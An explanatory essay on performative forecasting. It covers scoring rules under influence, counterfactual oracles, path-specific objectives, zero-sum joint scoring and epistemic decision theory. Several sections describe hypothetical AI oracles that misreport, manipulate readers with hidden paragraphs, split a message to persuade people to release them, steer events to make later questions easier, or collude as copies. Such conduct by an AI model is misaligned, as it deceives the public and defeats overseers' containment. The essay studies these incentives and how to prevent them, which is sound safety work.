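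The proof can be illustrated with a world in which announcing any probability makes it the true one. A forecaster with a Brier score would rather announce 0 than 0.40 there, because a certain outcome has an expected penalty of 0 and an outcome with probability 0.40 has one of 0.24. If her influence is slightly weaker, so that announcing *p* makes the true probability 0.90*p* + 0.04, only 0.40 is correct. But announcing 0 makes the true probability 0.04 and gives an expected penalty of 0.04, which is still far below 0.24. Every strictly proper rule gives some true forecasts better expected scores than others, so a small enough change to the world leaves a false forecast scoring better than the true one.

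Their next theorem concerns how often this happens. Suppose chance selects the function that describes the forecaster's influence, and the following conditions hold:

- The scoring rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable.
- The function is smooth, with a continuous second derivative.
- Its value and slope at each point vary continuously, with a bounded joint probability density, so no exact combination of the two has a positive probability.

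Then, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and the best for the forecaster's score. To first order, a tiny move away from a correct forecast doesn't lower her expected score through inaccuracy. The correct forecast can therefore be best only if such a move also doesn't raise her score by changing the event's probability. This requires either that the move doesn't affect that probability or that she would get the same score whether or not the event happens. Under the Brier score, the second condition holds only at a forecast of 0.50. Under the theorem's conditions, the probability that a correct forecast meets either requirement is zero.

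The theorem's conditions exclude many ordinary forecasts. A rain forecast does not affect the rain, so the function from forecast to true probability has zero slope everywhere and honesty is still best. If a central bank lends only when the forecast exceeds 50 per cent, the true probability jumps at that point, so the function is not smooth. The theorem applies where a forecast has a gradual effect throughout its range, as the forecast of a bank run might if depositors panicked at different forecast levels.

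### How false can the best forecast be?

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how far the best forecast can be from the truth. For an event that either happens or doesn't, let *g*(*p*) be the forecaster's stake after announcing *p*, meaning the difference between her score if the event happens and her score if it doesn't. The derivative *g*′(*p*) measures how severely the rule penalises small misreports. If a change in the forecast never moves the true probability by more than *L* times as much, then

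$$|p - q(p)| \le L\,\frac{|g(p)|}{g'(p)}$$

If *L* is less than 1, there is only one correct forecast *p*\*, and the distance from *p* to *p*\* is at most this bound divided by 1 − *L*. The original bank example reaches both limits exactly. With *L* = 0.25, a stake of size 0.30, and a derivative of 2 for the Brier score, the first limit is 0.25 × 0.30 / 2 = 0.0375. Dividing by 0.75 gives the second limit, 0.05, which is the distance between 0.35 and 0.40.

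The largest possible error is 0.5*L* with the Brier score and about 0.22*L* with the logarithmic score. At *L* = 0.25, that is 12.5 and about 5.6 percentage points. For example, a bank might have a 12.5 per cent chance of a run when the published forecast is zero, with each extra point in the forecast adding a quarter of a point to that chance. The forecaster then gets the best expected Brier score by announcing zero. The logarithmic score rules out that announcement because it would risk an infinite penalty. In the original bank example, the logarithmic score helps very little, since the best forecast is about 0.354 instead of the 0.35 that is best under the Brier score.

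For a single yes-or-no event, a designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a rule for which *g*(*p*)/*g*′(*p*) is small everywhere. For an exponential stake, *g*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*), this ratio is 1/*K*. Setting *K* to 25 limits the bank forecaster's error to one percentage point, with a best forecast of about 0.413 and a true probability of about 0.403.

The drawback is that the penalty for a misreport varies enormously with the true probability. With *K* = 25, a small misreport is penalised about 270,000 times as heavily at a true probability of 0.75 as at 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a human expert would have to be paid millions of dollars for accuracy at some probabilities and a few cents at others. A machine trained on such a score might predict badly wherever the penalty was small. They also prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this problem,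 and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

### Forecasts with three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every function with a given limit on influence. Suppose the forecaster must assign probabilities to no run, a slow run and a sudden run. If she overstates the chance of a sudden run and understates the chance of a slow one, the central bank may step in and make both less likely. She can then make the bank safer by misreporting those two probabilities while keeping her figure for "no run" roughly correct. This improves her score if she has already given "no run" a high probability.

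Her misreport and her gain are now in different directions. The designer can raise the stakes, which increases the penalty for misreporting the other outcomes but also the reward for making the likely outcome more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every scoring rule has some forecasts for which the penalty is too small compared with the reward. The unavoidable error is at least proportional to *L* when *L* is small.

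But the error they prove unavoidable is very small. Their construction gives a minimum of only about 0.013*L* as *L* approaches zero, with error measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the probabilities. The theorem rules out perfect control over the error, but a rule accurate enough for most purposes might still exist.

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated typical errors under the Brier score by simulating forecasters whose forecasts had a linear effect on the probabilities of the outcomes. With two outcomes, the largest errors matched the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the errors shrank, because the true probabilities followed the forecast so closely that even extreme forecasts were nearly accurate.

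They also generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes and obtained results from 948, because they stopped any calculation that took more than two minutes. The average error of the best forecast was 0.100, about the error from moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Half the errors exceeded 0.076 and a quarter exceeded 0.138. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10 per cent are common in their simulations.

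These forecasters had a lot of influence. The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies an average *L* of about 0.56, more than twice that of the bank's forecaster. Most published forecasts probably affect events less, so the simulations are poor evidence about the size of everyday errors. They do show that influence is not the only factor, because the error was more closely correlated with how far the correct forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

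### False forecasts and self-fulfilling ones

A forecaster who publishes 0.35 when the truth is 0.3875 reports a false probability. When several forecasts would each be correct once published, a forecaster can also steer events without reporting anything false, by publishing the one that makes the outcome most predictable. On the cubic curve in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the three correct forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent have expected Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09.

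A forecaster restricted to true forecasts would therefore never choose 60 per cent. She would be indifferent between 10 and 90, although a forecast of 10 leaves the bank fairly safe and a forecast of 90 probably ruins it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this preference for extremes holds under any strictly proper rule, not only the Brier score. A true forecast that lies between other true forecasts always scores worse than at least one of them. The exponential rule, which keeps misreporting small, would favour 90 per cent because it makes the forecaster gain from a run whatever she forecasts. A designer could reverse the rule to favour 10 per cent, but she would have to know which outcome she wanted.

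If the forecaster is not restricted to true forecasts, it minimises its expected Brier penalty on the same cubic curve by forecasting that a run is certain. Publishing that forecast raises the true probability of a run to 94.6 per cent and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054. The forecaster therefore commits both faults, giving a false figure and making a run more likely than any true forecast would.

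Each fault can occur without the other. The straight-line example has only one true forecast, so the forecaster can't choose among several, but she still misreports. Some learning methods settle on a true forecast without comparing how predictable each one would make the world, so they avoid both motives but may still settle on a harmful forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a forecaster is known to give true forecasts, people could ask her only questions that have a single true forecast with acceptable consequences. People would then need to know how readers respond to forecasts, which the designer of the scoring rule was assumed not to know.

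## Can the scoring be arranged so that changing the world does not pay?

A different scoring formula can shrink the bank forecaster's misreport, but she can still gain from what depositors do. The designer can instead keep an ordinary proper scoring rule and score only the forecasts that nobody reads, score each forecast against a world in which it had no influence, or score the forecaster against a rival.

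### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to identify which variables an agent might want to control. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it can change its utility by influencing that variable. For problems with a single decision, they prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

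The bank forecaster's diagram has two chains:

- forecast → depositors → run → score
- forecast → score

The short chain is harmless because it only makes her score depend on the figure she reports. The long chain passes through the depositors and the bank run, so she may have an incentive to control both. A rain forecaster can't have an incentive to control the weather under any scoring rule, because her diagram has no arrow from the forecast to the rain.

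Under the formal definition, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if using one act to influence it and a different act for everything else would change the agent's expected utility. Suppose the scorer records the bank forecaster's best forecast of 0.35, but depositors read a forecast of zero. The chance of a run falls from 0.3875 to 0.30, and her expected penalty falls from about 0.239 to 0.2125, so she has the incentive. If her best forecast were 0.50, she would not have it, because her penalty would be 0.25 with or without a run. The diagram would be the same in both cases. A chain of arrows therefore shows only that some numbers would create the incentive, whereas a missing chain rules it out for all numbers.

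*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same graphical test applies to intention, so an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a chain exists. Neither result implies that the agent will leave the variable alone. It may change the variable as a side effect, just as a lorry driver may wake the people whose houses he passes, even though he has no incentive to.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and receives a reward for each click. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that the system gains nothing by changing those opinions. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user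 would click with their original opinions and the designer has drawn the diagram correctly.

### The counterfactual oracle

In the bank example, the designer could cut the chain at its first arrow by hiding the forecast from depositors, but a forecast that nobody ever reads is useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke get round this by hiding it only occasionally and scoring it only then. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

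1. People ask a question that an automatic system will later be able to check, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this month.
2. The oracle writes down its answer.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare.
4. If the draw erases the answer, no person ever sees it. The automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle its reward.
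5. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

Let *E* be the event of erasure and *S* the score. The oracle's reward is *S* if *E* happens and zero if it does not, so the oracle can affect its reward only through what it writes on the occasions when *E* happens. This is effective disbelief applied to the event that someone reads the answer. The design depends on an independence condition, which for the bank is

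$$P(\text{run} \mid E,\, p) = P(\text{run} \mid E) \quad \text{for every forecast } p$$

In words, once the draw has erased the forecast, its content makes no difference to whether the bank suffers a run. If the newspaper erases one forecast in twenty, the oracle's expected Brier penalty is

$$0.05\,\big[(p - 0.30)^2 + 0.21\big]$$

This is smallest at *p* = 0.30. The chance of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect where the minimum lies. The uncertainty term is now a constant, so the oracle has no reason to distort its forecast. But on the other nineteen occasions, depositors read "30 per cent" and the true probability becomes 0.375.

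The draw must be beyond the oracle's control, as with any event that an agent is meant to ignore. If it could influence the draw, this oracle would prevent erasures, because it expects to lose 0.21 when the draw erases its answer and nothing when people read it. The draw should also come after the answer. An oracle that knew people would read its answer would expect a reward of zero whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to be accurate.

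Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in their simulation of company profits, using a small neural network that learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because publishing them raised the profits. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, a perfectly trained oracle forecasts 6, but the only forecast that would be correct once published is 10.5.

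### A forecast for a world without the forecast

The figure of 0.30 is the correct probability of a run if nobody sees the forecast. A regulator deciding whether to step in may want that figure because it measures the risk if she does nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about warnings. People who ask about future risks hope to make the answer false by acting on it. An oracle whose answer had to be right even after everyone had read it could not give them such a warning.

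A depositor who wants to know whether her savings are safe this month, after everyone else has read the same newspaper, needs the forecast that is correct once published, which is 0.40. She can work it out from the oracle's 0.30 only if she also knows how strongly readers respond. Armstrong suggests asking the predictor for forecasts both with and without the assumption of erasure, and using the gap between them to estimate how much a prediction might influence events. The forecast without that assumption brings back the original problem, so it is safer to use it for diagnosis than to publish it.

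Some questions have no outcome to check unless someone acts on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors try the treatment only when the oracle recommends it, no one will try it after an erasure, and the automatic system will have nothing to score. The people asking must therefore commit to testing the treatment whenever the answer is erased. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, takes the same approach to choosing between research teams. If the draw erases the answer, the funder picks two teams at random, pays both for a year and compares them. This arrangement lets the oracle name the team it expects to beat the others most consistently.

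Erasing a forecast also affects the world, whatever the forecast said. Depositors who expect one on the first of every month may panic if none appears. The independence condition still holds, because the outcome doesn't depend on the erased figure, but the oracle is now predicting how a bank fares when its forecast is missing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses to plan, so people always get an answer. This avoids the alarm, but the forecast then depends on how well the model describes a situation that never occurs.

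### Other oracles, leaks and later rounds

Now suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and each newspaper independently erases one forecast in ten at random. Depositors react to the forecast they see, or to the average if they see both. When the first newspaper's forecast is erased, they still see the second's nine times in ten. The first oracle should therefore predict a run with probability 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.25*p*₂, where *p*₂ is the second oracle's forecast, and the same formula applies to the second oracle with the forecasts swapped. Both do best by forecasting about 0.387, most of the way from 0.30 to the self-confirming forecast of 0.40.

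Each oracle has learned from a world that the other influenced, though neither tried to influence anything. On the cubic curve with correct forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent, two such oracles could settle near 90 if they started high. The newspapers can prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that both forecasts disappear together. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. Otherwise, the first oracle could expect the question to be asked again and predict what would happen once people had read the second oracle's answer.

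The independence condition also fails if information leaks. An employee might read an erased forecast and warn her relatives, or the forecast might influence the automatic scoring system. For the bank, a small leak does little harm. If one erased forecast in ten reaches the depositors, the oracle's best forecast moves only from 0.30 to about 0.303. But this oracle can only give a number. If an oracle that writes reports added a manipulative paragraph to an accurate forecast, its score would not fall if nobody read the paragraph, so even a tiny chance of a leak would make the paragraph worth writing.

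Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can't write such a paragraph, because it has to choose from a short list of answers that people have checked for safety. The list limits the damage, but people still read the answer and score it, so the oracle may still prefer an answer that makes itself come true. The list can also fail if several oracles each supply part of the answer. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, and one oracle supplies the first five binary digits of the answer and another the last five. Each half may be harmless even if the whole is a message that persuades people to release both oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking the second oracle only after checking and rewarding the first one's half.

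All these designs assume that the oracle maximises only its reward for the present question. Suppose the newspaper erases one forecast in ten, and next month it will ask the oracle ten more questions about the bank. Each forecast erased next month will have an expected penalty of 0.21 if the bank is still open, and none if a run has closed it. An oracle that minimises its total penalty over both months will forecast 0.54 today. This makes today's forecast less accurate if it is erased, but increases the chance of a run, and so of easy questions next month, in the nine cases in ten when depositors read it. Hiding the scored forecasts does not prevent this, because the oracle influences depositors through the unscored ones.

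A designer might try to rule this out by training the oracle on each question separately. *problems with counterfactual oracles* describes a design in which a secure automatic system computes the reward in training episodes, while in use episodes people read the answer and the oracle learns nothing. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates this design with a familiar form of machine learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use but only from randomly chosen cases. Even if the scoring gives the system a reason to care only about the present question, the training may not produce a system that does.

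### Leaving some effects out of the objective

A system that acts in the world can't hide its acts the way an oracle can occasionally hide its answer. Armstrong therefore generalises the design so that the agent chooses an act but treats one route of influence as if the agent had taken some default act instead. For the oracle, that route is people reading the answer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for agents that make a series of decisions.

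They divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designer chooses a default act *ā* and works out how the delicate part *Z* would develop after it. The agent then picks the act *a* with the highest expected value of

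$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

The agent counts every effect its act has on the ordinary part of the world, but evaluates the result as if the delicate part had developed as it would after the default act. In the diagram, the designer removes every arrow that leads from the agent's decisions to the delicate part, either directly or through the ordinary part.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary maximiser pushes him and collects 10. If the agent instead evaluates its plans as if the person stayed where he was, pushing him gains nothing, so it takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate part that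 it did not plan. (The example doesn't reward it for pulling him out.)

For the bank's forecaster, the delicate part is the depositors' state of mind. If the default is to publish nothing, she is scored as if depositors had seen no forecast, and her best forecast is 0.30, the same as the oracle's. If the default is to publish last month's forecast of 0.60, the relevant chance of a run, and so her best forecast, is 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. Neither default gives her a reason to influence depositors, so the designer can't use the test for incentives to choose between them. However, the default must not depend on the forecast she is about to make, because that would restore the removed arrow.

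The designer also needs to know how the delicate part would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this:

- simulate the world under some trustworthy default policy;
- use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes by itself;
- assume that it stays as it is now.

For a single forecast, the newspaper could publish nothing in some months and count the runs, but experiments are generally not enough for a series of decisions. Suppose a forecast changes how many people visit the bank's branches, and the queues affect both the bank's staffing costs, which should count, and the panic, which should not. To calculate the objective, the designer needs the queues that follow the actual forecast for the staffing costs and the queues that follow the default for the panic. No experiment can produce both at once, so the designer must rely on a simulation or further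 assumptions.

The delicate part must also be stable, meaning that it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in them without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But the drift did not stop, and even random recommendations caused some. The bank example has the same weakness. If depositors react more strongly, so that the true probability is 0.30 + 0.60*p*, a forecast of 0.30 raises that probability to 0.48 even when it is not an attempt to manipulate them.

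### Why nobody can score a forecast for an act not taken

Many forecasts influence events mainly through one decision maker. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. No single forecast for such a patient can be correct, because a forecast above 70 per cent triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20 per cent, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90 per cent. A forecaster scored by the Brier rule does best by announcing exactly 70 per cent, so the patient gets no extra care and probably dies. The expected penalty for that forecast is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any higher one.

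The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment option. This removes the loop, because neither forecast can change the chance of death given a particular treatment. An honest forecaster puts the chance of death at 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without. The hospital provides the care, and she expects a penalty of 0.16. If she instead says 95 per cent with extra care, the hospital decides that the care does harm and withholds it, so her false forecast is never tested. The hospital can score only her forecast of 90 per cent, which is accurate and has a lower expected penalty of 0.09.

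*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) states the general difficulty, which is that the decision maker takes only one act and so observes an outcome from only one of the forecast distributions. Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can secure honest forecasts from a single expert if the decision maker always takes the act with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designer does not have to say which are good. The designer could instead let the expert choose the act and pay her in proportion to the result, but would then have to put a value on every outcome.

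Decision markets, in which experts forecast what will happen if a decision maker adopts some policy, face the same problem. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits the economist Robin Hanson with introducing the term. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes such a market as a set of conditional markets, one for each possible act, and a rule that turns their final forecasts into a decision. If the rule always picks the act with the best forecast, traders may gain by misreporting. The usual solution is to choose at random, giving every act some chance and those with better forecasts a much higher chance.

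To see why this works, suppose the hospital provides extra care with probability 0.99 and withholds it with probability 0.01, then divides each penalty by the probability of the act that led to it. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.16}{0.99} + 0.01 \times \frac{0.09}{0.01} = 0.25$$

The probabilities cancel, so the total would be the same if the hospital almost always withheld the care. The forecaster can't gain by influencing the choice, and a false forecast for either act adds to her penalty. However, the hospital must sometimes do what it expects to be worse. Withholding care from one patient in a hundred would cause seven extra deaths per thousand patients of this type. Withholding care less often would save lives, but the penalties for the rare act would become larger and collecting enough cases to learn from would take longer. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid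 Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores peer prediction, which uses other people's reports in place of a truth that nobody can observe, as a way to avoid choosing at random.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson shows that the decision maker doesn't have to randomise if at least two forecasters compete. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others:

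$$S_i = s(p_{i,a},\, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_{j,a},\, q_a)$$

Here *a* is the decision maker's act, *q<sub>a</sub>* is the true distribution of outcomes after that act, *p<sub>i,a</sub>* is forecaster *i*'s prediction of it, *n* is the number of forecasters, and *s* is a symmetric and strictly proper score for which higher is better. After the subtraction, the forecasters' scores always add up to zero. If an act makes the outcome easier to predict, *s* rises by the same amount for every honest forecaster, and the subtraction removes the gain.

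The decision maker also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker takes the most favourable forecast for each act and then chooses the act that looks best. The table shows what happens at the hospital if both forecasters say 90 per cent without extra care but give different forecasts with it.

| A's forecast with care | B's forecast with care | hospital's choice | A's score | B's score |
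|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | extra care | −0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 95% | 95% | no extra care | 0 | 0 |

If only A lies, the hospital believes B's more hopeful forecast, provides the care and discovers that A was wrong. If both lie, either can gain 0.5625 by telling the truth. Understating the deaths fails too. If A says that only 5 per cent will die without extra care, the hospital withholds that care, and A scores 0.7225 less than an honest rival.

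Hudson proved that under these rules, honest forecasts by everyone form an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing only her own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the act he would prefer if he knew the truth, and all forecasts for that act are honest. The proof starts from the fact that everyone's expected score in equilibrium is zero. If someone has made a worse act look better than the best one, a rival can forecast the worse act honestly without changing the choice, and score above zero. If someone has made the best act look worse than it is, a rival can forecast it honestly, get it chosen and again score above zero, so neither situation can be an equilibrium.

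Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve the result for any decision maker's preferences. Ordinary training for accuracy is therefore unlikely to provide the same incentive by chance.

The theorem guarantees much less about forecasts for acts that the decision maker does not take. A moderately false forecast for such an act does not lower the forecaster's score, but a wildly false one gives her rival a reason to get the act chosen and expose the error. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more acts can choose at random, but only among acts he is willing to take.

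The acts also need full descriptions. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but doesn't say what he would order. A forecaster could still influence his choice of dish, for example by predicting a disappointing meal so that he orders something cheap. More detail makes the list of acts longer, but the diner can search it by repeatedly halving it, so a thousand possible lunches require only about ten comparisons.

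The same subtraction helps when a forecast affects the public directly, although the theorem doesn't cover that case. Suppose two forecasters publish figures for the bank and depositors react to the average. Forecaster A's expected advantage over B under the Brier score is

$$(p_B - q)^2 - (p_A - q)^2, \qquad q = 0.30 + 0.125\,(p_A + p_B)$$

The uncertainty term *q*(1 − *q*), which gave the lone forecaster a reason to announce 0.35, appears in both penalties and cancels. A therefore does best by announcing 0.40 whatever B announces, and the same holds for B. Competition leads both to the forecast that is correct once published, whereas the counterfactual oracle would have said 0.30.

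### Evidence and collusion

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight acts, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The decision maker was more likely to choose acts that the predictions made look good, and the training let the predictors take this influence into account. Predictors scored alone became the most accurate about the chosen acts, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight acts rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kept rising.

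In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than training in which predictions had no influence. Changing the scoring rule or the decision rule made no major difference. The experiments used a world with only eight acts, and the theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Real experts have different information, and Hudson leaves that case mostly to future work. In the experiment, though, the two predictions disagreed without this leading to dishonesty.

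In the preprint version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) finds that letting forecasters coordinate their reports can even help. If a decision maker averages the forecasts of three or more people, a single honest forecaster may be unable to correct the average, so a false average may persist. If forecasters can act together, all but one of them can move the average, raising their own scores and lowering the score of the one who is wrong. Any dishonest arrangement that leads to the wrong act then gives some group a reason to break it.

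That result assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores. The total is always zero, so the group can neither raise nor lower it by lying together. In the table, two forecasters who both say 95 per cent score the same as two honest ones. If both would gain even slightly from the hospital withholding care, for example because a rival clinic pays them, they stay honest only because each could break an agreement to lie and score higher at the other's expense.

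This temptation to tell the truth may be weak if the forecasters are copies of the same program. Suppose each is an evidential decision theorist and is certain that the other will reason exactly as it does. Each then expects the other to make the same choice, so it expects a score of zero whether it lies or not. It therefore ignores the 0.5625 it could win by being the only honest forecaster. A causal decision theorist who took the other's lie as given would still tell the truth to win the 0.5625.

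## Can an agent fit its predictions to the world without fitting the world to its predictions?

Hudson's forecasters stay honest because a rival would gain if they lied. A forecaster might also stay honest because it adjusts its predictions to fit the world and never counts it as a gain when its predictions change the world to fit them. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this of anyone who wants true beliefs. Machine learning researchers have studied a simple procedure that achieves it, with some loss of accuracy.

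### A bribe paid in true beliefs

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked what happens to epistemic utility theory when beliefs can affect the facts. In one of her cases, Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and may come out in a minute. They can read Emily's mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of them will come out with probability 1 − 0.5*x*. Each therefore has an even chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain that the grass is empty.

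Suppose Emily adds up her Brier penalties for eleven propositions, one about each child. If she believes her eyes, she is exactly right about the first child and gives the others a probability of 0.5 each, so her total is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can persuade herself that the grass is empty and the other ten will come out, she has a penalty of 1 for the falsehood and nothing for the rest. Greaves calls this offer an epistemic bribe. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work out the expected penalty for every credence in between:

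$$(1-x)^2 + 10\cdot\frac{x}{2}\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right) = 1 + 3x - 1.5x^2$$

This rises throughout the range from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, so even a little denial improves Emily's score. Whether denial helps depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With exactly four, every credence in the first child has an expected penalty of 1, and with fewer than four, Emily does best to believe what she sees.

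If we treat adopting a belief as an act and accuracy as its utility, both standard decision theories recommend taking the bribe. Evidential decision theory recommends denying that the child is there because the denial is evidence that the others will come out, and causal decision theory recommends it because the denial causes them to.

The two theories would disagree if a psychologist had studied Emily yesterday, predicted whether she would deny the child, and instructed the children then. Evidential decision theory would still recommend denial. Causal decision theory would recommend believing what she sees, because denying the child would add 1 to her penalty without bringing anyone out. But in Greaves's original case, the children respond to the belief itself. According to *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019), that case is the only one of her five that causes trouble for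 every version of the theory she considers.

### Judging a belief or the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein reply that we can evaluate a belief in two ways. They take the distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes butter when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. The list has the direction of fit of a desire, and the notes have that of a belief.

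On this view, an act is good to the extent that it makes the world more as the agent wants it, while a belief is good to the extent that it represents the world accurately. A belief gets no extra credit for having made itself true. Let *c* be the agent's present credences, *b* the credences it is evaluating, and *I*(*b*,*w*) the penalty for *b* if the world is *w*. The two evaluations are then

$$\text{state: } \sum_w c(w)\,I(b,w) \qquad\quad \text{act: } \sum_w c(w \text{ if } b \text{ is adopted})\,I(b,w)$$

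The two sums are equal for a belief that has no effect on the world, but they differ for Emily. Suppose she has taken the bribe. She knows that all ten children will come out and that her evidence shows another child on the grass, so credences of 1 in all eleven propositions would be perfectly accurate. But she can't adopt those credences without changing the chances, because if she stopped denying that the first child is there, each of the others would have only a chance of one half of coming out. She therefore scores best by keeping her present beliefs, even though she can describe beliefs that fit her present situation better.

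Konek and Levinstein consider a person epistemically irrational if she prefers another state of belief to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence. By this standard, the bribed Emily is irrational and the honest one is not. Konek and Levinstein apply the same standard to two more of Greaves's cases. Bob is about to leap a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his confidence that he will. Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who prefers unconfident people, so if her credence in being promoted is *x*, her chance is 1 − *x*. The table also includes the bank's forecaster, with her forecast treated as if it were a belief.

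| case | chance produced by credence *x* | best credence as an act | credences that match the chance they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | *x* | 0 or 1 | all |
| Alice's promotion | 1 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bank run | 0.30 + 0.25*x* | 0.35 | 0.40 |

If Bob evaluates his beliefs as acts, he will move towards certainty about his leap, in either direction, because certainty makes the outcome predictable. Under Konek and Levinstein's standard, he has no reason to change his belief, because whatever he believes, he can see that his belief matches his chance of success.

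This standard identifies acceptable beliefs but doesn't tell Emily how to reach them, and it sometimes requires her to give up accuracy. Konek and Levinstein accept both points. They compare the bribe to choosing a birthday present for your partner. If you only want the present to match her wishes, you can buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she already wants may produce a worse match, but it is the better method if the present is supposed to fit her wishes rather than the other way round. They also agree that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy. They regard this as a practical judgement, like deciding to read your sister's diary to learn something.

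Their account has a more technical weakness. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others. So if Emily is certain that the grass is empty and uses her own probabilities to estimate her penalty, she will expect no penalty. To condemn her, Konek and Levinstein add a principle that someone who knows the objective chances should estimate accuracy with those chances, even if her own credences differ. They concede that this principle is not fully general, because someone could be bribed to have false beliefs about the chances themselves. Emily will therefore reject her false belief only if she both prefers the right direction of fit and evaluates the belief with information that contradicts it.

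### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson argue that Emily would not gain accuracy by taking the full bribe. Her eleven beliefs commit her to many others, which the calculation above leaves out. For example, if she is certain that the grass is empty and that the second child will come out, she must also be certain that the two children will not both be outside. This is another mistake, and she would make a great many more like it.

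To count them, Joyce and Weatherson consider all 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outside. The honest Emily gives a probability of 1/1,024 to each description that includes the first child and zero to the rest. Her Brier penalties for all the descriptions add up to 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999. The bribed Emily is certain of a description in which the grass is empty and the other ten children are out. That description is false, and she gives zero probability to the true one, so her penalty is 1 for each and 2 in total.

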